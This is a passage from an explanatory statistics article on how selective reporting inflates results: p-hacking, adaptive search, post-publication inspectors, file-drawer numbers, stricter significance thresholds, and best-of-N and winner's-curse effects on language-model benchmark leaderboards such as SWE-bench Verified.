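| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% | 18.2 |

Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) objects to the emphasis on the 61% figure. No single practice raises the false positive rate above 12.6%, and the blog considers using all four in every study to be fraud, even if professional organizations tolerate it. The objection is fair for typical researchers. But the equivalent numbers of trials roughly multiply (1.9 × 1.6 × 2.4 × 2.6 is about 19), because each choice can be combined with all the others. Someone who makes four small choices may feel they have tried four things when the effect is that of 18 trials.

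Repeated checking raises the false alarm rate more slowly than independent tests do, because each test reuses the earlier data. A researcher who starts with ten people per group, tests again after adding one person to each, and stops at a significant result or at 50 per group gets a false alarm 22% of the time. That is about the same rate as for five independent tests, though the researcher may run up to 41. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted to looking at the results to decide when to stop collecting data.

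Their remedy is disclosure. They want authors to fix the stopping rule in advance, list every variable and condition, and give the results with excluded observations put back and without control variables. They recommend the word "only", as in "participants reported only their age and gender", because an author who had left out a measure would then be lying. They accept that these rules won't stop deliberate deception.

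### Adaptive search

Even a complete list of trials can understate how much selection took place if each trial depended on earlier results. Suppose a developer tries ten useless adjustments to a method, all on the same test data. Each adjustment changes the score by an independent random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the changes add up when the developer combines adjustments. The developer keeps every adjustment that raised the score, reverses every one that lowered it, and tests the combination.

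The combined gain is the sum of the absolute values of the ten changes. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ gives a z-score that averages 2.52 and is significant about 93% of the time. Correcting for the developer's 11 trials with Šidák's formula lowers the false alarm rate only to about 43%.

The correct number is much larger because ten choices between keeping and reversing lead to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible final versions, and this procedure finds the best of them without testing the rest. A Bonferroni correction for 1,024 trials would be valid, but applying it requires knowing every version the developer might have ended up with if the noise had been different, and in real projects nobody could list them all.

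### Checking published results against fresh data

Testing on fresh data removes the need to know how many trials were run. The developer's combined version has an average gain of zero on new test data, however long the search was.

Komiyama and Maehara propose an inspector who acts after publication. The reporter publishes $k$ results with average $\bar v$. The inspector draws $k$ new datasets at random from the same population, runs the method on them and gets an average $\bar v_I$. Without selection, both averages have the same mean, so

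$$Z = \sqrt{\frac{k}{2}}\,(\bar v - \bar v_I)$$

follows the standard normal distribution. The inspector declares the published results biased if $Z$ is at least $z_\beta$, where $z_\beta$ is short for $\bar\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$ and $\beta$ is the chance of accusing an honest reporter.

Their fifth theorem combines the inspector with the minimum improvement $\mu_{\text{gap}}$. Suppose the method is useless but the published results pass the test for exceeding $\mu_{\text{gap}}$ at level $\alpha$. Passing means that

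$$\bar v \ge \mu_{\text{gap}} + \frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt k}.$$

The inspector's average is normal with mean zero and variance $1/k$, so with probability $1-\delta$ it is at most $z_\delta/\sqrt k$. Subtracting and multiplying by $\sqrt{k/2}$ gives

$$Z \ge \sqrt{\frac{k}{2}}\,\mu_{\text{gap}} + \frac{z_\alpha - z_\delta}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The right-hand side is at least $z_\beta$, so that the inspector detects the bias, whenever

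$$\mu_{\text{gap}} \ge \frac{\sqrt2\,z_\beta - z_\alpha + z_\delta}{\sqrt k}.$$

With all three levels at 0.05 and ten published results, a minimum improvement of 0.74 is enough.

The printed theorem requires 1.26. Its proof subtracts the $z_\alpha$ term instead of adding it and drops a factor of $\sqrt2$ in the last step. At ordinary significance levels, these errors make the condition stricter than necessary, so the theorem still holds. One line also omits the $1/\sqrt k$ in the inspector's noise, but the next line restores it.

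The condition doesn't depend on the number of trials $N$, so the inspector is equally likely to catch a result that barely passes whether the reporter chose ten datasets out of 30 or out of 30 million. The required minimum also shrinks as the published list grows, to 0.23 for 100 results, so the long lists that helped the selective reporter so much before now help the inspector.

In their simulation, Komiyama and Maehara set the minimum at 0.5 and let the reporter publish the best ten of 30 null results. The inspector detected the bias more than 90% of the time. A direct calculation puts the detection rate at about 92% for reports that pass the minimum. Only a little over half of all reports pass it, so a useless method passes both checks about 4.5% of the time.

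They also compared how often an honest reporter with ten unselected datasets can establish a real effect. The reporter could do so more often under their inspector model than with the conservative p-value. These results come from the test formulas at the 0.05 level.

| Test of ten honest results | $\mu = 0.5$ | $\mu = 1$ | $\mu = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 94% | 99.9% |
| Minimum improvement of 0.5, as used with the inspector | 5% | 47% | 94% |
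| Conservative p-value for ten out of 30 | 0.1% | 7% | 55% |

The inspector also wrongly accuses 5% of honest reporters, which the table leaves out.

The comparison is biased toward the inspector, who has ten extra datasets. Anyone with ten fresh datasets could ignore the published results and run the ordinary test on them alone. This would be a better way to find out whether a method works, because the test has a 5% false alarm rate whatever the reporter did, requires no minimum improvement, and raises the detection rate for an effect of 1 from 47% to 94%.

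Comparing the two averages tests only whether the published results are typical. The true effect cancels out of $\bar v - \bar v_I$, so the inspector is just as likely to detect selection when the method works as when it does not. If a developer whose method has a true effect of 1 publishes the best ten of 30 results, the inspector flags them about 79% of the time, so a flag does not mean the method is useless.

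Komiyama and Maehara tested the inspector on their 66 real datasets, where the five best results had made logistic regression look better than gradient boosting. They drew five datasets at random as the inspector's sample 1,000 times, and the inspector detected the bias in 959 of those draws. This is close to the 96% we would expect if logistic regression is really about 0.6 standard deviations worse, as the original p-value suggested. Detection was harder in simulations where the inspector had to estimate the variance.

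### Who pays for the sample, and where it comes from

An inspector who uses as many fresh datasets as the reporter published does as much computing as the published results required. Using fewer makes the check less sensitive: against ten published results, the smallest detectable excess is 0.74 standard deviations with ten fresh datasets and 0.90 with five. An unlimited number would lower it only to 0.52, because the noise in the published results remains.

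Replicating a software result may take an afternoon of computing, but replicating a clinical trial may take years. Komiyama and Maehara think that verifying results after publication is more promising than controlling selection at submission. They want replication to require fewer resources and earn more credit, since it usually gets less recognition than a new result. Simmons and colleagues want reviewers to require an exact replication from authors who can't justify their choices. The people who benefit from the claim would then do the extra work, but they would also have another chance to select a favorable result. If there is no effect, an author who runs the replication three times without disclosing it has a 14% chance of getting at least one significant result.

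The inspector can be selective too. A rival developer who looks for datasets on which the method fails will find a large gap between the published average and the average on "fresh" datasets. Someone with no stake in the result can avoid this bias by sampling datasets at random, as can an inspector who commits to a list of datasets before running anything.

The theorem also assumes that both samples come from the same population. This was true in the experiment with 66 datasets because the inspector drew from the same 66 as the reporter, sometimes including the published ones. In most other cases, it is debatable. If the reporter tested on short time series and the inspector on long ones, a difference in results may mean only that the method suits short ones. Replications of genetic associations had the same problem when the new sample had a different ancestry. In a field where everyone uses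 the same few benchmarks, there may be no unused data left.

### The file-drawer number

Without fresh data, a reader can still work out how much hidden selection it would take to explain a claim away. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed such a number for collections of published studies. Suppose $k$ published results have a combined z-score of $z$. Now add $X$ unpublished results, sitting in researchers' file drawers, that average zero. The total stays the same, but the combined z-score falls to $z\sqrt{k/(k+X)}$. It reaches the cut-off of 1.645 when

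$$X = k\left(\frac{z^2}{1.645^2} - 1\right).$$

If $X$ is implausibly large, the reader can supposedly dismiss hidden studies as the explanation.

The best ten of 30 null results have a combined z-score of about 3.35, which gives a file-drawer number of 31. A reader who doubts that anyone would hide 31 results would accept the claim, although the reporter hid only 20. The number is too high because the formula assumes that hidden results average zero, while results left out for being low average less than that, here $-0.53$. Scargle made this objection in a 1999 article on the file-drawer problem. In the article's example, 50 of 1,000 studies are significant, and the formula gives nearly 3,900 hidden studies when the true number is 950.

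In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask Rosenthal's question under a different assumption. They consider a company that privately tests $N$ variants of a language model and submits the highest scorer to a public ranking, where it beats a fixed competitor. They calculate how large $N$ could be before the published lead stopped being evidence that any of the variants is really better than the competitor.

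### Why correlated variants count as fewer trials

Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so their scores rise and fall together. Yang and Chen scale every score to have variance 1. Let $\rho_w$ be the correlation between two variants' scores and $\rho_b$ the correlation between a variant and the competitor. A variant's lead over the competitor is the difference of two scores, with variance $2(1-\rho_b)$. It splits into two independent parts:

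- a part $G$ that is the same for all the variants, with variance $1+\rho_w-2\rho_b$;
- a part of its own, with variance $1-\rho_w$.

Suppose every variant is exactly as good as the competitor. Under the null hypothesis that none is better, this is the case in which a large lead is most likely. Once we fix $G$, the leads are independent, and each stays below $m$ with probability $\Phi\big((m-G)/\sqrt{1-\rho_w}\big)$. The argument for the smallest of $N$ p-values then applies, and averaging over $G$ gives

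$$P(\text{best lead} > m) = E_G\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{m-G}{\sqrt{1-\rho_w}}\right)^{N}\right].$$

If $\rho_w = 1$, the variants are copies of each other and $N$ makes no difference. If $G$ has no variance, the leads are independent and we get Šidák's formula. Even variants with unrelated scores have correlated leads, because they are all compared with the same competitor, whose luck affects every lead.

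For any correlation in between, we can find the effective number of trials, which is the number of independent trials that would require the same cut-off. The table is for 27 variants, with $\rho_b = 0.5$ and a significance level of 0.05. One documented case, on a different ranking, had 27 variants.

| Correlation between variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|---|
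| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

A single variant would need 1.645, and Bonferroni's correction for 27 would require 2.90.

The effective number of trials depends on which distortion we want to match. The best of 27 leads with a correlation of 0.56 is too high by 1.3 standard errors on average, the same as the best of six or seven independent leads. The cut-off, however, corresponds to 14 independent leads, because correlated results behave more like independent ones far out in the tail. The simulations of flexible analysis show the same pattern, with all four practices together equivalent to 18 trials at the 0.05 level but 24 at the 0.01 level.

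Nobody outside the company knows the correlation either, so Yang and Chen report a sensitivity curve that gives, for each assumed correlation, the largest $N$ at which the claim would still be significant. The top model on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, led by 2.61 standard errors. That lead would still be significant with 13 hidden variants if their correlation was at least 0.42, and with 17 if it was at least 0.56. Bonferroni's correction, which requires no assumption about correlation, allows up to 11 variants.

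The assumed correlation must be the lowest between any two variants, not the average. If nineteen variants are near-copies and one is very different, the average correlation is high, but the different variant still gives the company a second real chance at a lucky score.

### Which correlation to use

Choosing the wrong correlation can change the answer a lot. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small language model and tested them on two benchmarks: MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. With all the questions pooled, two variants' answers typically had a correlation of about 0.90. But when the variants were ranked by the plain average of their two benchmark scores, the correlation between their scores was only 0.46.

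The difference comes from the weights. The noise in a benchmark's score shrinks as the number of questions grows, so in an equally weighted average most of the noise comes from the smaller benchmark. GSM8K had under 9% of the questions but contributed 91% of the variance. The variants' correlation was 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU, and weighting these by 91% and 9% gives about 0.45. The pooled figure mostly reflects MMLU, which has most of the questions.

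Selection acts on the score that decides the ranking, so the relevant correlation is 0.46. With $\rho_b = 0.5$, 27 variants count as about 17 independent trials at that correlation, but as only about four at the pooled correlation of 0.90. Someone who used the pooled correlation would greatly underestimate the possible effect of selection.

The lower figure treats the 57 MMLU subjects as fixed and only the questions within them as a random sample. If we treat the subjects as a random sample too, MMLU contributes 87% of the variance and the correlation rises to 0.92. It is hard to say whether a benchmark's subjects are a sample from any larger set, and we can't determine it from the data.

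How closely variants' scores correlate also depends on how a company makes the variants. Yang and Chen found a typical correlation of 0.81 in a family trained with preference optimization, which adjusts a model towards preferred answers and changed this one very little. Typical correlations were well below that in larger families they trained with ordinary fine-tuning on different data and settings. They therefore treat their measured values as illustrations, not as safe lower limits for a company's private variants.

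### An audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 pairs of adjacent models from different providers on the older leaderboard, testing whether the higher-ranked model in each pair was better. In 391 pairs, the lead wasn't significant even before correcting for selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 95% of the leads were at most 0.78 standard errors.

This result is little evidence about hidden selection, because sorting several hundred models by score puts similar ones next to each other, and we should expect small gaps between neighbours. Models far apart in the ranking may still differ clearly. But a one-place advantage on this leaderboard is usually no evidence of a better model, whether or not anyone tested variants in private.

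Adjusting for selection could overturn only the three claims that were significant without it. With 27 hidden variants and a correlation of 0.56, the top model's lead of 2.61 standard errors is no longer significant. The third-placed model's lead of 1.81 loses significance with as few as three variants. The second-placed model is so similar to its competitor that the formula doesn't apply at a correlation of 0.56, but its lead of 3.26 passes the Bonferroni cut-off. On a newer version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 remains significant under every adjustment for 27 variants at the same correlation.

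The top claim would survive 27 variants only if the correlation between them were at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. Among public model families scored on the same benchmarks, the highest minimum correlation was 0.79. Organizations submitted an average of six models each to the leaderboard, and about 3% submitted 27 or more, but these counts don't show how many variants were tested because they exclude models that were never submitted.

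The method covers any way of choosing from a fixed set of variants, but not cases where a company uses its benchmark scores to decide which variant to build next, as in the example of the ten adjustments. Yang and Chen therefore suggest that leaderboard operators ask companies for the number of variants and a record showing that the set was fixed before the company saw any benchmark results.

### Thresholds that allow for searching

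A journal could instead set a cut-off high enough to allow for the number of trials it expects researchers to run, but researchers may respond by running more. If the journal corrects for five trials, a researcher who needs a significant result can run ten.

McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, account for this response when setting the significance threshold. In their model, a researcher collects independent samples one at a time, tests each, and reports the best result. Because journals reward significance, the researcher's best strategy is to continue until a result is significant. The end of a grant, a rival's publication, or some other event eventually forces the researcher to stop. Let $\gamma$ be the probability of completing the next trial before that happens.

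Suppose each trial of a useless method is significant with probability $s$. A researcher who has completed a trial runs another one only if the result was not significant and time allows, which has probability $\gamma(1-s)$. The expected number of trials, for someone who completes at least one, is therefore $1/(1-\gamma(1-s))$, and the chance of ending with a significant result is

$$\frac{s}{1-\gamma(1-s)}.$$

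Setting this equal to $\alpha$ and solving gives the level that each trial has to meet:

$$s = \frac{\alpha(1-\gamma)}{1-\alpha\gamma}.$$

For small $\alpha$ this is close to $\alpha(1-\gamma)$. McCloskey and Michaillat use data on how many medical and social science studies researchers finish and publish to derive a rule of thumb of dividing the significance level by five, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.8. At the 0.05 level, the cut-off rises from 1.65 to 2.31 for a one-sided z-test and from 1.96 to 2.57 for a two-sided test. The final version, *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking* (2026), states the rule for medical science.

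With $\gamma = 0.8$, researchers who search this way under the ordinary cut-off get a false alarm 21% of the time and run an average of 4.2 trials. The stricter cut-off lowers the false alarm rate to 5% and raises the average to 4.8 trials. The increase in trials is quite small in this model because deadlines end most searches anyway. Setting the cut-off at 0.05 divided by the original average of 4.2 would have given a false alarm rate of about 5.7%.

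The rule reduces power for honest researchers. A single one-sided test that detects an effect 80% of the time at the 0.05 level detects it only 57% of the time with a cut-off of 2.31. But journals can apply the rule without knowing anything about the individual study, and it remains valid if the trials are positively correlated instead of independent.

A stricter threshold gives only limited protection. A level of 0.01 keeps false alarms below 5% for any one of the four practices that Simmons and colleagues simulated, but the rate is 8.4% for three of them together and 21.5% for all four. A cut-off of 2.31 is enough for the best of 27 model variants only if the correlation between them is about 0.86 or more.

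Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* recommends the same level of 0.01 for a different reason. From a random selection of published p-values, it estimates that at most a quarter of published results in psychology could be false positives, and that a level of 0.01 would bring this below 5%. It aims to limit the share of significant findings that are false, which depends on how many of the tested effects are real. McCloskey and Michaillat instead limit how often a useless treatment looks significant, so the two approaches could easily have led to different levels.

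The model's researchers stop as soon as they have a significant result, but real researchers may keep searching for a smaller p-value. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, considers how this affects p-curves, which show how a literature's significant p-values are distributed. Real effects produce more p-values near zero than near 0.05. If researchers who reach 0.04 keep searching for 0.03 or 0.02, a literature with no real effects starts to look like one with many. Data Colada's revised test also examines the p-values below 0.025 separately, which makes this kind of search less likely to produce a false positive. A lower official threshold would give researchers a reason to search for p-values that low.

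The one-fifth rule depends most on $\gamma$. A value of 0.8 means a researcher has time for about five trials on average, which may be reasonable for studies that take months. A developer who can start another run in a minute might have a $\gamma$ of 0.99, which allows about a hundred runs on average. With the cut-off at 2.31, that developer would get a false alarm about half the time. Keeping the false alarm rate at 5% would require a cut-off of about 3.28, and every tenfold increase in the number of runs the developer has time for would raise it again.

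## Best-of-N scores in machine-learning evaluations

AI systems often make several attempts at a task, and a score based on several attempts isn't necessarily inflated. Suppose a language model works on 500 programming tasks. It always solves 300 of them, never solves another 100, and solves each of the remaining 100 half the time. Its developer lets it attempt every task ten times and could publish any of these figures:

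| What the developer reports | Score |
|---|---|
| The average of ten complete runs | 70% |
| The best of ten complete runs | about 71.5% |
| The share of tasks that at least one of ten attempts solves | 80% |
| The score of a system that makes ten attempts and submits one | depends on how well it chooses |

Only the best complete run is best-of-N reporting. The next run will score 70% on average, so the extra 1.5 points are luck.

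The 80% figure is called pass@10. (The $k$ in the general name, pass@k, is the number of attempts, not the number of published results.) If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k for that task is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as for the smallest of several p-values. A developer who has made $n$ attempts and had $c$ successes can estimate it as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

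which is the probability that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ include a success. With one success in ten attempts, pass@5 is 50%. The estimate uses every attempt, so the developer has nothing to choose from. It is an honest figure if the label is clear, and a useful one for people who can check answers, as with computer-checked proofs. Someone who can't tell which attempt worked, and picks one at random, gets 70%.

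A system that submits one of its ten attempts might choose by majority vote, by running tests it wrote, or by asking another model to judge. If it chooses without the answer key, it can choose the same way for every user, so its benchmark score reflects the performance users get. But the developer can still inflate the score by trying 20 ways of choosing on the benchmark and reporting only the highest score.

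### Where the trials come from

A developer can create trials by changing the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), the training settings, the wording of the prompt, the datasets or the model variant. For models that work as agents, the developer can also change the scaffold, or harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and decides when to retry. Five seeds, four prompts and three scaffolds make 60 combinations. If all 60 are equally good and their scores are independent, the highest score is on average 2.3 standard deviations too high.

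How much of the winner's lead is real depends on what the developer changed. If the developer only reran the same model, the whole lead is luck. For example, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a problem in an open-source software project and is graded by the project's own tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve 138 of these tasks over 64 runs. If o3 solved the other 362 practically every time, and results on different tasks are independent, the score of a single run has a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. The best of ten runs would then be at most 1.8 points too high on average.

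A new training seed produces a different network, which may really be better. In the earlier example of a hospital choosing among ten versions of one model, 0.3 points of the winner's 1.7-point lead were real. None of that lead counts toward a claim that the training method is better, because the next person to use the method will get a new seed.

Changing the scaffold can make a large, real difference to a model's score. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points this way. Trying several scaffolds and keeping the best is sensible engineering, but the resulting score measures the model and scaffold together.

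Marie mainly objects to the tables that companies publish when they launch a model. A company may search through many configurations for its own model and copy its rivals' scores from older announcements. On the AutomationBench benchmark, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its Opus 5 model, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. A gap that large is hard to explain by luck, and Marie suspects differences in the benchmark version, tools, budgets or scoring.

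### When one side searches harder

One system can outscore another just because more candidates were tried for it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, 2026) simulated two systems whose candidates, such as different prompts, all have the same true score of about 59.6%. Each candidate answers the same 500 questions, and each system reports its best candidate's score. System B always has three candidates.

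| Candidates for system A | Overstatement of A's score, in points | How often A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48.3% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62.1% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76.4% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86.3% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94.0% |

The last column follows from the fact that all the candidates are equally good and face the same questions, so each is equally likely to get the highest score. When A has 50 candidates against three, it has the top scorer with probability 50/53, or 94.3%. The simulated figures are slightly lower, presumably because of ties. If the two systems answer different questions, chance differences between the questions make the advantage of the larger search smaller. With 100 candidates against five, the system with more candidates scored higher 87.6% of the time, whereas the same reasoning gives 95.2% for shared questions.

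The overstatement is close to what the expected maximum predicts. A single score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, but part of that comes from whether the sampled questions are easy or hard, which affects every candidate equally. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Multiplying this standard deviation by the expected maximum gives a predicted overstatement of 1.6 points for three candidates and 4.3 for 50.

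Zhang and colleagues propose repeated splitting as a remedy. The developer first fixes the list of candidates and then takes a set of questions not used in the search. The developer uses a random half of the questions to set each candidate's weight, then applies those weights to the candidates' scores on the other half. The developer repeats this with several random splits and averages the results. In the simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.4 points of the truth for every number of candidates. This was an easy test, though, because the simulated candidates were all equally good, and in that case any weighted average of held-out scores is unbiased.

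The effect was smaller in their tests with real models. They tuned prompts for 11 openly available models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark, using two tuning methods and four budgets. The best candidate's score exceeded a reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and tuning method.

But the reference value is the expected score of a rule that picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to $e^s$ for a candidate that scored $s$, not the best candidate's true score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a candidate that scores 0.1 higher gets only about 11% more weight, and the reference is close to the candidates' average score. Much of the excess is probably just the real difference between the best prompt and a typical one.

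When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the best candidate's score was off by 0.22 points on average and the repeated-split estimate by 0.24. Both correctly indicated whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. A developer who searches among many equally good candidates can overstate the result by four points, but this experiment doesn't show that ordinary prompt tuning produces errors that large.

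### A leaderboard selects even when nobody cheats

The top score on a public leaderboard is the best of many noisy results, even if every developer ran one model once and submitted the result. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the resulting overstatement for 14 benchmarks. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries at the end of February 2026. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and correcting for the overstatement lowers both to 78.3%.

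The 0.9-point difference amounts to four or five tasks. If all 173 entries were equally good and their luck were independent, the top score would be almost five points too high, since a score near 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. The estimate is much smaller because most entries are far behind the leaders and because entries tend to solve the same tasks.

The correction uses a method called the m-out-of-N bootstrap. In this name, N is the number of tasks, so the steps below use $T$ for it instead:

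1. Make a table with a row for each task and a column for each entry.
2. Draw $m$ rows at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Xu and colleagues set $m$ to $T^{0.9}$, rounded down, which is 268 for 500 tasks.
3. Rank the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
4. Take the entry that came first and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
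6. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/T}$, here 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.
7. Subtract the result from the top score on the leaderboard.

Drawing whole rows keeps all entries' results on a task together, so the method needs no assumption about how their scores correlate. Repeating the calculation for second place, third place and so on gives a correction for each position. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points. The published figure of 0.9 is the average for first and second place, because two entries tied.

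An ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark has. If two entries are equally good but one scored two points higher by luck, this bootstrap treats the two points as a real difference, so the entries swap ranks too rarely and the estimated overstatement is too small. Drawing fewer tasks makes the scores noisier, so the lucky gap matters less. But real gaps also matter less, so the method can correct too much.

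Xu and colleagues show both effects with two simulated models and 500 tasks. With true scores of 50% and 50.5%, the worse model wins 43% of the time, and the winner's score is about 1.25 points too high. The correction reduces this error to about 0.2 points. With true scores of 50% and 60%, the winner's score needs almost no correction, but the method still subtracts 0.18 points.

They also prove that the correction removes the main part of the bias as the number of tasks grows, provided that entries are either exactly tied or clearly different. The proof requires $m$ to become a negligible share of $T$. Under the rule $m = T^{0.9}$, $m$ is 268 when $T$ is 500, which is more than half, and it would fall to a tenth of $T$ only with ten billion tasks, so the evidence for the method has to come from tests.

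In the main test, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, ranked the entries on one half and checked the top entry's score on the other. They did this 200 times for each of the 14 benchmarks. The average error in the top score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. These errors are about 40% larger than for the full leaderboards, because half a benchmark is noisier than the whole. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18.

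The correction did less well elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, the second-place score went from 0.66 points too high to 0.72 too low. On a set of 50 airline customer-service tasks, the top score went from 4.35 points too high to 1.59 too low. Removing the average bias also doesn't make an individual score precise. In a simulation modeled on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the winner's average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21, but its typical error (the root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55.

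The benchmarks vary widely in how much correction they need.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Correction to the top score, in points | Entries in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 3.86 | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 3.07 | 5 of 7 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 0.18 | 1 of 7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 1.50 | 9 of 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.90 | 13 of 173 |
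| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 0.54 | 3 of 208 |
| WildBench | 988 | 0.09 | 2 of 63 |

Benchmarks with few tasks tend to need the largest corrections. The telecom benchmark is an exception because one entry is clearly ahead of the rest. When entries are equally good, it takes four times as many tasks to halve the overstatement.

### Who is really in first place

The order of the top entries is even less certain than their scores. When Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the top three entries came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the draws. For each entry, they calculated a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of the draws, and they put neighboring entries in the same tier if their ranges all share at least one rank. The leading tier has 13 entries at 80% coverage, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%.

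Each of the 13 entries combines a model with a scaffold, so the same model can appear more than once. Three of the top seven use Claude 4.5 Opus, and their scores range from 76.8% to 79.2%.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer who claims a new record should lead by more than the estimated overstatement. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it isn't a significance test. The 0.9-point estimate applies to the leaders of February 2026, not to earlier record holders, and each earlier record was probably too high as well, which offsets part of the bias in an increase. Still, an increase of less than 0.9 points is at most four tasks, which is weak evidence of progress. In the audit of 394 neighboring pairs on another leaderboard, almost no one-place lead was significant.

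The corrections account only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. They treat each entry's answers as fixed, so they leave out variation between runs of the same model and can't be used to tell whether a developer ran it ten times and submitted the best run. They also treat the 500 tasks as a random sample from a larger set. If only these 500 tasks are of interest, there is no sampling error to correct.

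This benchmark also has larger problems. On February 23, 2026, four days before the date of the leaderboard that Xu and colleagues analyzed, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Software engineers had reviewed the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions, in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). OpenAI also tested models from three companies and found that all of them could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task description for some tasks, so those tasks must have been in their training data.

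OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew this recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Neither flawed tasks nor memorized ones are a selection effect, and redrawing the tasks can't reveal either problem because both kinds appear in every draw.

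### Reused test sets

When a benchmark stays public for years, developers can also search adaptively, using each score to decide what to try next, as with the ten useless adjustments in the earlier example. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, warned that findings from repeatedly analyzing one sample may not hold in the wider population. Machine-learning researchers nevertheless kept using the same public test sets for years.

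The inflation seems to have been small. In 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could repeatedly check their progress on one set of data, which determined a public ranking, but the final ranking came from a separate set that the organizers used only once. If competitors had mostly been fitting noise in the first set, their scores would have dropped on the second. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, Kaggle competitors have a reason to avoid overfitting because they know a hidden test will decide the result, and many public benchmarks have no such test.

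Selection also inflates scores less when the test set is large. A model that answers 90% of MMLU's 14,042 questions correctly has a standard error of 0.25 points. The best of 15,000 equally good models would score only about one point too high if their scores were independent. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, the same selection would add more than five points. Adaptive searching can inflate scores more than this, but its effect is also smaller on a large test set because the scores are less noisy.

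*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes the Ladder algorithm, which organizers can use to limit adaptive searching. The leaderboard records the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by a significant amount, the developer sees the new score and the record is updated. Otherwise, the developer gets no feedback. In the earlier example, a developer whose adjustments each changed the score by less than the required amount would learn nothing about any of them, and so couldn't combine the lucky ones.

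A counting argument explains the protection. Let $\eta$ be the required improvement, $n$ the number of test questions and $s$ the number of submissions. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the record can change at most $1/\eta$ times. If the organizers round each new score to a multiple of $\eta$, there are at most roughly $(s/\eta)^{1/\eta}$ possible sequences of feedback, and a developer who reacts to feedback can follow only that many paths. Adding up the chances of a misleading score over all these paths, as in Bonferroni's correction, limits the error from luck to about

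$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(sn)}{\eta n}}.$$

The leaderboard can also be wrong by up to about $\eta$, because it ignores smaller improvements. The two errors are equal when $\eta = (\ln(sn)/n)^{1/3}$, and the guarantee in *Climbing a shaky ladder* has this form.

The guarantee holds for any strategy but is very loose. Ignoring constant factors, the expression comes to about 11 percentage points with 1,000 submissions and 14,042 questions, and about 30 points with the same number of submissions and 500 tasks. A competitor with several accounts may also be able to collect more feedback than the calculation allows for.

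Hardt now sees the lack of overfitting as part of a wider pattern. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that model rankings carry over well from one dataset to another but accuracy figures don't. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images that more than 15,000 papers have used, as on ImageNet, the main image benchmark of the 2010s. When researchers retrained the important ImageNet models on a deliberately different dataset of the same size, their order stayed the same.

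A winner's curse can inflate the top scores on a leaderboard without changing the ranking. Models from different years of the ImageNet era could differ by far more than the noise, so a small overstatement of each score would rarely change their order. By contrast, the top seven entries on SWE-bench Verified are within 2.4 points, or 12 tasks, of each other.

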